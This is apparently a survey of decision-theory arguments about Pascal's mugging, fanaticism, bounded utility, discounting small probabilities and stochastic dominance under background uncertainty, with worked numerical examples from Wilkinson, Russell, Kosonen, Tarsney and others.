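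One of Wilkinson's arguments begins with a principle he calls Scale Independence, which says that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. Suppose that, at some small probability, no prize is better than a given sure value. If a large enough prize at that probability beats a smaller sure value, we can scale both options up until the sure value reaches the original level. The prize then no longer beats it, which violates Scale Independence. If instead no prize at that probability beats any positive sure value, however small, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial gain at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

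Bounded utility violates Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor should not change which gamble an agent prefers. Pascal would give up 10 sure days for a 99 per cent chance of 100, but he would not give up a million sure days for a 99 per cent chance of 10 million. Cube-root utility satisfies the principle, so the principle allows some risk aversion but rules out a ceiling on utility. Wilkinson thinks the principle would be wrong for money or apples but right for value itself, because each unit of value must count the same. A defender of the ceiling can accept that every unit is equally valuable but deny that an agent must be equally willing to gamble for each one.

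Wilkinson also adapts an objection from population ethics. If the value of having a child depended on the average happiness of everyone who ever lived, a couple would need to study ancient Egypt before deciding. Wilkinson thinks a theory of risk should not make choices depend on such remote facts either. He defends Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every possible outcome should never change which option is better. Pascal's utility function violates this principle because his willingness to gamble depends on how many days he already has.

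Wilkinson does not discuss one exception, the utility function 1 − e^(−v). Adding a constant to every value multiplies the gaps between utilities by the same factor, so the ranking never changes. This function has a ceiling and is timid about gains. But it has no floor, and the harm from a loss grows exponentially with its size, so an agent who uses it is extremely vulnerable to threats. Apart from a straight line, only exponential curves keep the ranking unchanged in this way, so no utility function with both a floor and a ceiling does.

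Wilkinson's final argument concerns uncertainty about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less about than ancient Egypt. Suppose that a long shot is no better than a sure good, and that Background Independence is true. An agent who is unsure how much value there was in the Indus Valley adds the same uncertain value to both options. For some heavy-tailed distributions of that value, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some, so the agent should prefer it. But the agent knows that years of research would settle what happened, and that whatever the research found, the long shot would again be no better. It seems irrational to hold a preference that any discovery would overturn. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept recklessness.

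This last argument does not directly affect an agent who maximises a bounded utility function, because such an agent's preference before the research is always an average of the preferences it might have afterwards. The agent has already rejected Background Independence, so the argument about Egypt is the relevant one.

### Russell's replies

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, examines the idea that distant events should not matter. Under its general form, which he calls Separability, if one prospect is better than another, it is still better when we add the same distant prospect to both, even if that distant prospect is uncertain. He shows that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

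His proof uses three lotteries for creating happy lives. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer at every level, so W is better than either. X and Y both depend on the same extra coin flip. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

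| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

Suppose that one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. Since W is better than X and better than Y, Separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land. If only the number of lives matters, either Separability or stochastic dominance is false. Russell keeps stochastic dominance and accepts the bizarre conclusion that what happens in distant places can affect which option is best.

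A narrower principle avoids the contradiction by applying only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and it is still strong enough to support recklessness. But Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to believe the narrower principle without also having reason to believe the full version, which fails. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson answers this objection and a similar one by Zachary Goodsell, and maintains that the premises of the argument from Egypt can be justified.

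Russell also describes a way to keep full Separability by giving up the assumption that only the total number of lives matters. In his model, the value of nearby events and the value of distant events have separate ceilings, and total utility is their sum. Distant events then never affect the ranking of options that differ only nearby, and no prize is large enough to make an agent reckless. This answers the charge that bounded utility must make the ranking of options depend on remote galaxies.

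The drawback is that a population's utility depends on where people live. If n billion lives in one galaxy have a utility of n/(n + 1), then one billion lives in each of two galaxies have a total utility of 1, but two billion in one galaxy have only 2/3. The model also needs a limit on the number of regions. If life can spread to any number of separate clusters, as Wilkinson supposes, total utility is again unbounded unless later clusters count for less and less.

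### Dominance, regret and infinite prizes

Unbounded utility also conflicts with dominance. Beckstead and Thomas derive a conflict from recklessness alone, without assuming expected utility theory. Recklessness implies that for any payoff, there is a second payoff such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances together is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than every result it could produce. This violates the principle that anything better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble, since the gamble would have to be better than itself.

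Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how such preferences can lead to a loss. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and to add $100. The journey costs $50, so Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She does not know the result of her own ticket, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she was certain to do worse than if she had stayed at home.

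Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle says that if she would find one option at least as good as another after learning any possible answer to a question, she should find it at least as good now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. One reply is that Lin's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, each individually rational. But as Russell and Isaacs observe, this reply would equally excuse losses in cases with finitely many answers, and most defenders of expected utility treat those losses as a sign of irrationality.

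An agent with bounded utility satisfies the principle, but the principle also allows infinite utilities. For example, an agent could put a ceiling on the value of all earthly goods and still rank salvation infinitely above them. Russell and Isaacs therefore do not present their argument as a case for bounded utility. Lin gets into trouble because her ticket has no fair price. It is worth more than every finite sum, but less than anything else worth more than every finite sum.

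The same reasoning undermines the argument about the Indus Valley, which assumes that an option cannot be better now if it would be no better whatever we discovered. Suppose Lin's ticket is an ordinary one and the stranger's pays $1 more at every level. Stochastic dominance implies that the stranger's ticket is better. But whatever the stranger's ticket turned out to pay, Lin would then prefer her own. A reckless agent can always construct such a pair, so stochastic dominance and the assumption about discoveries together rule out recklessness. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists both this result and the argument that adds Background Independence and reaches the opposite conclusion. Wilkinson's premises, in their general form, therefore cannot all be true.

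Recklessness about finite prizes also leads back to Pascal's wager. For any sure finite payoff, a reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some sufficiently large finite prize. An infinite prize at the same odds is at least as good, so the agent also prefers that gamble to the sure payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants can either build a utopia or spend their resources researching how to obtain an infinite good. The research is hopeless, but they can never be completely certain of this, so if they are reckless they may continue it forever.

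Someone who concludes that utility is bounded may still be unable to act on that conclusion. Suppose an agent is unsure which theory of value is correct, treats this uncertainty like any other under expected utility theory, and prefers whatever every theory prefers. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory's utility is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, even if that theory's weight is one in a billion. Pascal had the same problem with his prior, where a small credence in a heavy tail was enough to restore the mugging. Beckstead and Thomas note that he could escape by following only the theory he thinks most likely, but he would then have to ignore every other theory, however plausible.

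Another argument for a ceiling comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which derive both probability and utility from preferences and imply that utility is bounded. The online post *Utility need not be bounded* accepts that the theorem follows but rejects the axioms. Its amended set constructs probability and utility in the same way as Savage's but permits unbounded utility. The two sides disagree about how the axioms should treat options with infinitely many outcomes, and the ceiling depends on that treatment.

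### Between recklessness and refusal

Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, argues that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuition against long shots in its full generality. It conflicts with the plausible principles that preferences never run in a circle, that they respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, someone who always refuses long shots will prefer each prospect in a series to the one before, yet consider the last worse than the first.

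A bounded utility function can satisfy all three principles if utility approaches its floor and ceiling without reaching them. Anyone who maximizes such a function must therefore accept some long shots, contrary to the general intuition. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and someone's life is so bad that its utility is only 10⁻²⁰. They can either double that utility for certain or take a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of an ordinary life with a utility of 0.5. The long shot adds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to expected utility, 5,000 times as much as the sure improvement. The bounds protect Pascal because his life is already fairly good, but they would protect someone close to the floor much less.

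Tarsney's argument does not show that anyone must take every long shot. The *Summary* describes a middle position, permissivism, on which an agent's preferences are incomplete and neither the long shot nor the sure good has to be better. Pascal could then rationally keep his wallet or hand it over. Tarsney thinks sceptics about long shots should find this more appealing than a rule against taking them.

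## Ignoring small probabilities and trimming tails

Pascal could also keep his credences and his unbounded utility but change the rule that combines them. The simplest change is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero and then maximise expected utility as usual. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, suggested this in a 1714 letter, where he wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting.

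### The case for a threshold

Monton argues that in some situations people who maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up poor and close to death, for no good reason. In an extreme example from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every 50 years. Heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails brings 50 years of torture for everyone on Earth. If Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Accepting still has higher expected utility than refusing, though it almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture.

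The long-run argument for expected utility does not help here, because the policy most likely to turn out best is to refuse.

Advocates have chosen very different thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's threshold is far lower, between the chances of flipping 50 and 51 tails in a row, or very roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. He thinks each person may set their own. Kosonen finds that reasonable for private preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is really better.

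Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal only just avoids giving the mugger his wallet. He put the chance that the mugger had magic powers and would keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, which is low enough to ignore. But he put the chance of the powers alone at one in a quadrillion, which is above the threshold. If he had been sure that a magician would be honest, he would have handed over the wallet.

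Nicholas Smith defended a more permissive view in 2014. As Kosonen reports, he holds that a rational person may ignore small probabilities but need not, and that the threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many possible results. If it doesn't apply to them, the view would not help Pascal, because the mugger's offer has only two possible results. Smith wanted a unique value for the Pasadena game. Someone who ignores every game longer than ten tosses values it at about 0.65, close to the 0.69 obtained by adding the results in the order of the tosses. The threshold also gives a reason to use that order, since longer games are less likely.

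### Splitting one outcome into many

The simple rule fails when every outcome is improbable. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random from −1 to some large number. If the largest prize is $20,000, the game is worth about $10,000 on average. But each of the 20,002 results has a probability below 1 in 10,000, so Buffon would have to ignore all of them.

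A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold can exclude any outcome if we describe that outcome finely enough. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of ten more years of happy life. The probability of that single outcome is far above any sensible threshold, but those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a negligible probability. The value of the offer should not depend on how finely someone describes it.

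Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. This makes the different ways of spending ten equally happy years a single outcome, but it does not help with Pruss's game, where every result has a different value. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring results until each group is probable enough to count. That would work for Pruss's game, though the answer may then depend on where the groups are divided.

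The rule also violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Under the rule, a free ticket with a negligible chance of paying $1 million, and otherwise nothing, is only as good as no ticket. Monton proposes adding dominance as a separate principle. He also argues that expected utility theory has the same fault, since it ignores differences in states that are possible but have a probability of exactly zero.

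One could instead bring the ignored outcomes back to break ties. Kosonen shows that this is not enough. Suppose the threshold is 3 per cent, utility equals money, and two tickets have these prizes:

| Ticket | Chance of $100 | Chance of $10 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| B | 2% | 49% | 49% |

Ticket A pays $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01, and nothing otherwise. Ticket B is the same except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one state, which has probability 0.01. The rule ignores the $100 prizes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Ticket A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × 10, or about $5.05, and ticket B is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10, or $5. The rule prefers A, even though B pays at least as much in every state, because it ignores B's improved prize.

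### Ignoring states of the world

Another repair is to ignore improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. This takes more information than the simple rule, because we must know what every option pays in each state, not only how likely each prize is. When we compare tickets A and B this way, we ignore both states in which either ticket pays $100. The tickets then tie, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of B.

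But the states that matter depend on which options Pascal is comparing. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and Pascal ignores states with a probability below 2 per cent. The double ticket pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing. The safe ticket always pays $10. The single ticket pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1.

- Double against safe: the numbers 1 and 2 have the same consequences, so they form one state with a probability of 2 per cent. Pascal counts it, values the double at $20, and prefers it.
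- Safe against single: he ignores the number 1, which has a probability of 1 per cent, and prefers $10 to $1.
- Single against double: the tickets pay different amounts on the number 2, so 1 and 2 are now separate states. He ignores both and prefers $1 to nothing.

His preferences are circular. He can avoid this by dividing up the states with all three tickets in view. He then ignores 1 and 2 throughout and chooses the safe ticket. But if someone then withdraws the single, he switches to the double, even though he wouldn't have chosen the single anyway. If he instead compares each ticket separately with doing nothing, his ranking is consistent, but he makes the mistake about tickets A and B again.

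### Trimming the distribution

More promising versions ignore only the extremes of a distribution. They order all outcomes from worst to best and apply a threshold to the combined probability of everything beyond a certain point. Splitting an outcome into more specific ones then makes no difference, because the pieces stay together in the order.

Stochastic discounting, as Kosonen calls it, caps gains at the highest sufficiently probable level and caps losses in the same way. Pruss's proposal is similar, but it splits the threshold equally between the two ends of the distribution and needs no zero point to separate gains from losses. In his random-number game, it changes $20,000 to $19,999 and −$1 to $0, which leaves the average unchanged. Beckstead and Thomas formulate tail discounting, which removes both ends, rescales the remaining probabilities, and uses the removed parts only to break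 ties.

The St Petersburg game shows how these versions work. It pays 2ⁿ ducats if the first heads comes on toss n, and the chance that it lasts more than ten tosses is 1/1024. Suppose we trim this top 1/1024 of the distribution by counting those results as zero. Each of the first ten results adds 1 ducat, so the value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + … + (1/1024 × 1024) = 10

Capping the longer games at 1,024 ducats instead adds 1/1024 × 1,024 = 1 ducat, for a total of 11. Tail discounting, which also trims 1/1024 from the bottom, gives about 10.02 ducats. Halving the trimmed share adds 1 ducat to the game's value. The game is worth about 13 ducats with trimming at roughly Buffon's threshold, about 17 at Condorcet's and about 50 at Monton's.

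Trimming works for every tail because it depends on a quantile, the level that a given share of the distribution exceeds. For any probability distribution over finite amounts, there is a finite level that less than 1/1024 of the distribution exceeds, and the same holds for any other share. Ignoring or capping everything beyond that level makes the average finite. A penalty on variance fails when the tail index is 2 or less, because the variance is then infinite. Trimming both ends also treats threats and promises alike, which a penalty on variance does not.

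A finite value may still depend heavily on the threshold. The table shows the value of a Pareto distribution when the trimmed results count as zero.

| Tail index | Full mean | Without the top thousandth | Without the top millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.97 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1/2 | infinite | 999 | about 1 million |

The choice of threshold hardly affects a gamble's value if the tails are light. But if the tail index is 1/2, the threshold determines almost all of the value, so two people who agree about every fact but choose different thresholds could differ a thousandfold about what the gamble is worth. With Solomonoff's prior, no program can calculate the cut-off in general.

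Tail discounting can also fail because of Pascal's other prospects. Kosonen points out that if Pascal already has a non-negligible chance of something at least as good as the mugger's prize, the prize falls in the part of the distribution that tail discounting keeps. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an afterlife better than 10¹⁸ happy days, and his threshold is below 1 in 1,000. He then counts the mugger's extra 10⁻¹⁶ chance, so he pays. A version that trims changes from the status quo avoids this, because the change the mugger offers is still very improbable.

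Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounters cannot avoid this kind of difficulty. They need a procedure for separating the improbable outcomes they should ignore from those they should not, such as the ones in Pruss's game. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives verdicts as reckless as those of expected utility or produces cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid the dilemma.

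### From the median to risk-weighted utility

If Pascal trims almost half of the distribution from each end, only the median is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that a player has a 1/2 chance of winning no more than 2 ducats and a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4. Any amount from 2 to 4 is therefore a median, even though the game's mean is infinite.

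Choosing by the median ignores far too much in a single decision, because it means preferring a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1 and a 49 per cent chance of death to doing nothing. The rule works better when applied to whole policies. If a bet has a stake of 1 util and a 1 in 100 chance of returning 200, the median result of one bet is a loss of 1 util, but the median result of 1,000 independent bets is ten wins and a net gain of 1,000 utils, the same as the expected gain.

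The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility reduces the influence of unlikely gains gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its formula. Order the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, and let pᵢ be the chance of getting at least uᵢ. The value of the gamble is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Each term in the formula is the improvement in utility over the previous level, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r curves upwards, so improvements that happen only in the best few cases get a weight smaller than their probability.

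The function r(p) = p^1.2 produces the common choices in the Allais paradox, even if utility equals money. In the first pair of options, the lottery is worth about $2,398, less than the certain $2,400. In the second pair, a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 is worth about $661, more than a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, which is worth about $658. Under the same function, the St Petersburg game is worth about 8.7 ducats.

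| Rule | Weight on an improvement with probability p | Value of the St Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | infinite |
| Cap on the top 1/1024 | p, or 0 if p is 1/1024 or less | 11 |
| Tail discounting at 1/1024 | 0 up to 1/1024, then a straight line up to 1 at 1023/1024 | about 10.02 |
| Risk-weighted, mild | p^1.2 | about 8.7 |
| Risk-weighted, strong | p² | 3 |
| Median | 0 below 1/2 and 1 above it | 2 to 4 |

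Suppose that r(p) = p^k and that the gains have a tail index of a. The chance of gaining more than x then has a weight of roughly x^(−ak), as if the tail index were ak. The gains have a finite value only if

ak > 1

or k > 1/a. Any k above 1 is enough for the St Petersburg game. The gains in Wilkinson's Aquila game, with an index of 1/2, need a k above 2, and gains with an index of 1/10 need a k above 10. No power works for an index of 0. More generally, if r gives every positive probability some positive weight, a game can defeat it by making the prizes grow as fast as the weights shrink. Only a weight of exactly zero below some threshold tames every tail, and that is trimming.

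A cautious r gives a small chance q of a loss a weight of about kq, so the tail of losses keeps its index and becomes k times as heavy. When k is 3, the Aquila game's gains have a finite value but its losses are still infinite, so the whole game is worth minus infinity. Pascal would also give in to threats more readily than before. Tail discounting avoids these problems because its weights flatten out at both ends. Beckstead and Thomas treat it as an extreme form of Buchak's theory, and it counts as timid in their trilemma.

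### What the threshold hides

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent who ignores states below a probability threshold will be indifferent between two risks below it, even if one is much more likely or has a much worse outcome. The agent will also refuse any bet on an ignored state, whatever the odds. Breaking ties by expected utility removes the indifference, but only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, Pascal would still accept a penny to raise his risk of death from zero to 1 in 20,000.

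Kosonen shows that stochastic and tail discounting also violate the independence axiom. Suppose Pascal can choose between two tickets, each with a 98 per cent chance of paying $1. In the other 2 per cent of cases, the plain ticket pays nothing, while the risky ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and costs him $1 million if it lands tails. If he ignores losses with a probability below 2 per cent, the plain ticket is worth 98 cents and the risky one 99 cents, so he prefers the risky ticket, however large the loss. But if he knew that the 2 per cent case had arisen, he would much rather have nothing than toss the coin.

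A dealer can exploit this. Pascal holds the risky ticket and knows that, if the 2 per cent case arises, someone will offer to cancel the coin toss and he will accept. His ticket is therefore in effect the plain one, which he likes less, so he pays the dealer a small fee to make the toss binding. He could have had the same gamble without the fee by keeping his ticket and turning down the later offer.

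Pascal could decide at the start to turn that offer down and stick to that plan. Kosonen thinks this makes matters worse, because he would have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million in order to win $1. She adds that even without a dealer, he would choose to commit himself to the toss if he could. She concedes that calling this irrational may beg the question against someone who already prefers the risky ticket. People who maximise the expectation of an unbounded utility can also be exploited, as Lin's wasted trip to Long Beach showed, though Lin's case required a game with infinitely many possible prizes and Pascal's requires only two tickets and a coin.

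### Small chances that add up

Risks that are negligible individually can be large together. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines that unhealthy food raises the risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time will ignore them all, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent. The commenter also proposes an inverse lottery with 10,000 tickets, in which one ticket holder, chosen at random, must pay $20,000 and the others each receive $1. Anyone who ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 will expect to gain $1 from a ticket, while the organiser makes $10,001 from the lottery.

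Pruss responds by trimming policies instead of single decisions. A policy of eating badly has a 63 per cent chance of causing illness, and no threshold would remove a probability that large. Monton and Smith reply similarly to an objection by Yoaav Isaacs, holding that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Kosonen notes that this does not help against the dealer, because the dealer's two trades are not alike.

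Applying the threshold to whole policies instead of single choices weakens the defence against muggers. Suppose Pascal expects to meet ten muggers, each with an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days. A policy of paying them all has about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of succeeding at least once. That is above Monton's threshold, so Pascal should pay all ten, though he would refuse any of them alone. If the muggers would all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10⁻¹⁶ and he can still refuse them.

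Groups face the same choice between judging one decision and judging many together. According to a *Summary* of Kosonen's chapter on the far future, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If each dollar does equal good, a $1,000 donation reduces the risk by 1 in 100 billion. Condorcet would count the whole programme but ignore the donation, Monton would count both, and Buffon would ignore both. Kosonen argues that donors can judge the collective effort instead of their own share.

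### A threshold set by a lifetime

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to make the threshold for ignoring small probabilities less arbitrary. It accepts the long-run argument for expected utility but points out that some chances are too small for the results to average out within a lifetime. If Pascal accepted one deal per second for 60 years, each with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success, he would make about 1.9 billion deals and have a 99.9999999998 per cent chance of never winning.

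The post therefore suggests ignoring a probability if

number of such deals in a lifetime × probability < 1

In its example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three kinds of action. The first takes 1 unit, succeeds a third of the time and has an expected utility of 2, so repeating it gives an expected total of 2,000. The second takes 5 units, succeeds 1 time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20. The agent can try it 200 times and expect two successes, for a total of 4,000. The third has an astronomical expected utility but succeeds only once in 100 trillion attempts, and the agent has time for just 333. Under the rule, the third action's value is treated as zero, so the agent should choose the second.

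In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao uses a similar appeal to repetition to argue in favor of maximizing expected value. If people think of each decision as part of a larger series, Zhao argues, all but the most risk-averse will want to choose the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive when the series is long enough for the gains to arrive, but 60 years is far too short for deals that each have a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off.

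The post acknowledges that a limit of 1 is probably too high. Most drivers can expect fewer than one fatal crash in a lifetime, so the rule would tell them not to wear seat belts. A cautious person could lower the limit to 0.001, but the post offers no principled way to choose the number. It also leaves open whose lifetime matters, since a gamble that is almost certain to fail for one person may pay off for a species. One commenter proposes using whichever threshold gives the best median result over a whole life. This replaces an arbitrary number with a calculation, but the calculation requires the full distribution of everything that might happen to the person.

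Another commenter objects to the sudden jump. Someone who will live for 80 years would devote their whole life to preventing a near-infinite harm that strikes every 79.99 years on average, but would ignore the same harm if it struck every 80.01 years. One reply is that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so concern should fade gradually as the harm becomes rarer. But if the harm is bad enough, it outweighs everything else until concern reaches zero. A third commenter makes this point about a gradual cut-off between one expected event per lifetime and one per hundred lifetimes, which only moves the jump from 80 years to 8,000. The commenter concludes that bounded utility may be the only way to remove the jump.

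## Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to choose a threshold, and the proposed thresholds differ enormously. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tries to derive a boundary between ordinary bets and muggings from a much weaker rule, which nearly all decision theorists accept in part. This boundary depends on how unsure the agent is about the rest of the world.

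### The rule on its own

Stochastic dominance compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value, not by their results in each state of the world. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates the first because it is at least as likely to pay at least any given amount.

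Almost everyone agrees that it is irrational to choose an option if another available option dominates it. Tarsney adds that every other option is permissible.

By itself, stochastic dominance permits almost any choice. Paying the mugger gives Pascal a higher chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, while refusing gives him a higher chance of being no worse off than he is now. Neither option dominates, so he may do either. But the rule also lets someone prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, even though the second option seems obviously better.

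### Adding the rest of the world

The analysis changes if the agent cares about the total value in the world, which is the value the choice produces plus the value of everything that exists whatever the agent does. The agent is very uncertain about this background value, and the uncertainty is the same for every option.

Tarsney's basic gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The alternative is to do nothing. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and an exponential tail on each side. Its density at v is

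e^(−|v|/ρ) / 2ρ

where ρ sets the spread. Tarsney takes ρ to be about 167 lives, which puts the background between −500 and 500 lives with a probability of 95 per cent.

The table compares doing nothing with the basic gamble and with a long shot that has a 0.5 chance of causing one death and a 0.001 chance of saving 2,000 lives. The gamble gains 0.5 lives on average and the long shot gains 1.5.

| Total value of at least | Do nothing | Basic gamble | Long shot |
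|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 lives | 99.8750% | 99.8754% | 99.8747% |
| 0 | 50.00% | 50.15% | 49.90% |
| 1,000 lives | 0.1250% | 0.1254% | 0.2244% |

The basic gamble improves the chance of reaching all three levels, and the same is true of every other level. To see why, take any level x. The gamble lifts the total over x if it succeeds and the background is less than two lives short of x. It drops the total below x if it fails and the background is less than one life above x. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble helps as long as

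P(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > P(x ≤ background < x + 1)

The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the inequality holds at every level if the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of three lives. With this background, the density changes by less than 2 per cent over that distance. The basic gamble would dominate doing nothing for any ρ above about 2.1 lives.

Tarsney proves a general version. Each option has a curve showing its chance of yielding at least x, leaving out the background. The area between the curves where the first option's is higher is divided by the area where the second's is higher. The first option dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest ratio between background densities at points no further apart than the best and worst results of the two options. Stretching the background brings the ratio of densities closer to 1, so any bet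 with a higher expected value than its rival will dominate it if the background is wide enough.

### Why long shots are different

The long shot has three times the average gain of the basic gamble, but it lowers the chance that the total is at least 0. When the background is just above 0, one death takes the total below 0, and a 0.001 chance of success is too small to make up for this.

Increasing the prize does little to help, because a success can lift the total above any given level at most once, whether it saves 2,000 lives or 10⁵². The table shows the minimum probability of success at which a bet with a 0.5 chance of causing one death is better than doing nothing. The Cauchy background has the same 95 per cent range as the Laplace one but much heavier tails.

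| Lives saved | Higher expected value | Dominates, Laplace background | Dominates, Cauchy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |
| No limit | any chance | 0.30% | 0.93% |

With two lives at stake, the dominance rule requires taking the bet at almost as low a probability of success as expected value theory does. With 2,000 lives at stake, it requires the bet only if the probability of success is at least 12 times the minimum under expected value theory.

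The same calculation applies to Pascal's wallet. Suppose that he gives the mugger's promise a credence of p, that the wallet is worth 1 util, and that the background is a Laplace distribution with a large ρ, measured in utils. However much the mugger promises, paying can dominate refusing only if

p > 1/ρ

approximately. If ρ is a billion, a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is far too low, and Pascal may keep his wallet. He would still have to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 utils in return for 1 util, because that bet does dominate.

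Pascal never has to give up more than about p × ρ utils. Tarsney calculates that if ρ is 1,000, Pascal has to give up only slightly more than 10 utils for even a 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward. A ceiling on utility gave almost the same formula, with the room below the ceiling in place of ρ. Here the limit comes from Pascal's uncertainty instead, so he doesn't have to value large rewards any less. The same limit applies to threats.

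### The tails the argument needs

Dominance has to hold at every level, including extremely bad ones, so the far tail of the background matters. Tarsney requires tails that are exponential or heavier. The density of an exponential tail falls by a fixed share with each additional life, so the ratio between densities at nearby points is bounded. This ratio is also bounded for a power-law tail.

A bell-curve background does not make the basic gamble dominant, because the curve's density falls by a larger share with each step away from the centre. Suppose the background is a bell curve with the same 95 per cent range of −500 to 500 lives. The basic gamble then raises the chance of reaching every level down to about −31,000 lives, but lowers the chance of reaching levels below that. The bell curve gives outcomes that bad a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰, but lowering the chance of reaching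 any level is enough to prevent dominance.

A background with a lower bound also fails. If the background total could not fall below some level, a bet that might lose a life would create a small chance that the overall total falls below it.

A heavy tail in what the mugger might deliver causes the problem, and in Wilkinson's model of the future a heavy tail stopped expected value theory from ranking any options. But a heavy tail in the background value, which exists whatever the agent does, helps to justify ordinary choices. With a Cauchy background, no option has an expected total value, because the background's mean is undefined. The basic gamble still dominates doing nothing, so the agent has to choose as expected value theory would if the background were left out. Pascal is also permitted to refuse the mugger, because the mugger's odds are too low relative to the width of the background.

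### The theorem on independent noise

The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered the same effect independently. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves that if X and Y are any two gambles with finite means and X has the higher mean, there is some random amount Z, independent of both, such that X + Z dominates Y + Z. The converse also holds, so no independent background can make the gamble with the lower mean dominate. If all the moments of X and Y are finite, Z can be chosen to have finite moments too, so the background doesn't need a power-law tail.

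The proof uses the fact that the difference between the gambles' means equals the net area between their cumulative probability curves. Adding Z replaces the gap between the curves at each point with a weighted average of the gaps around it. If Z is spread widely enough, each average has the same sign as the whole net area, which is positive. The difficult part is finding a single Z that makes the average positive at every point.

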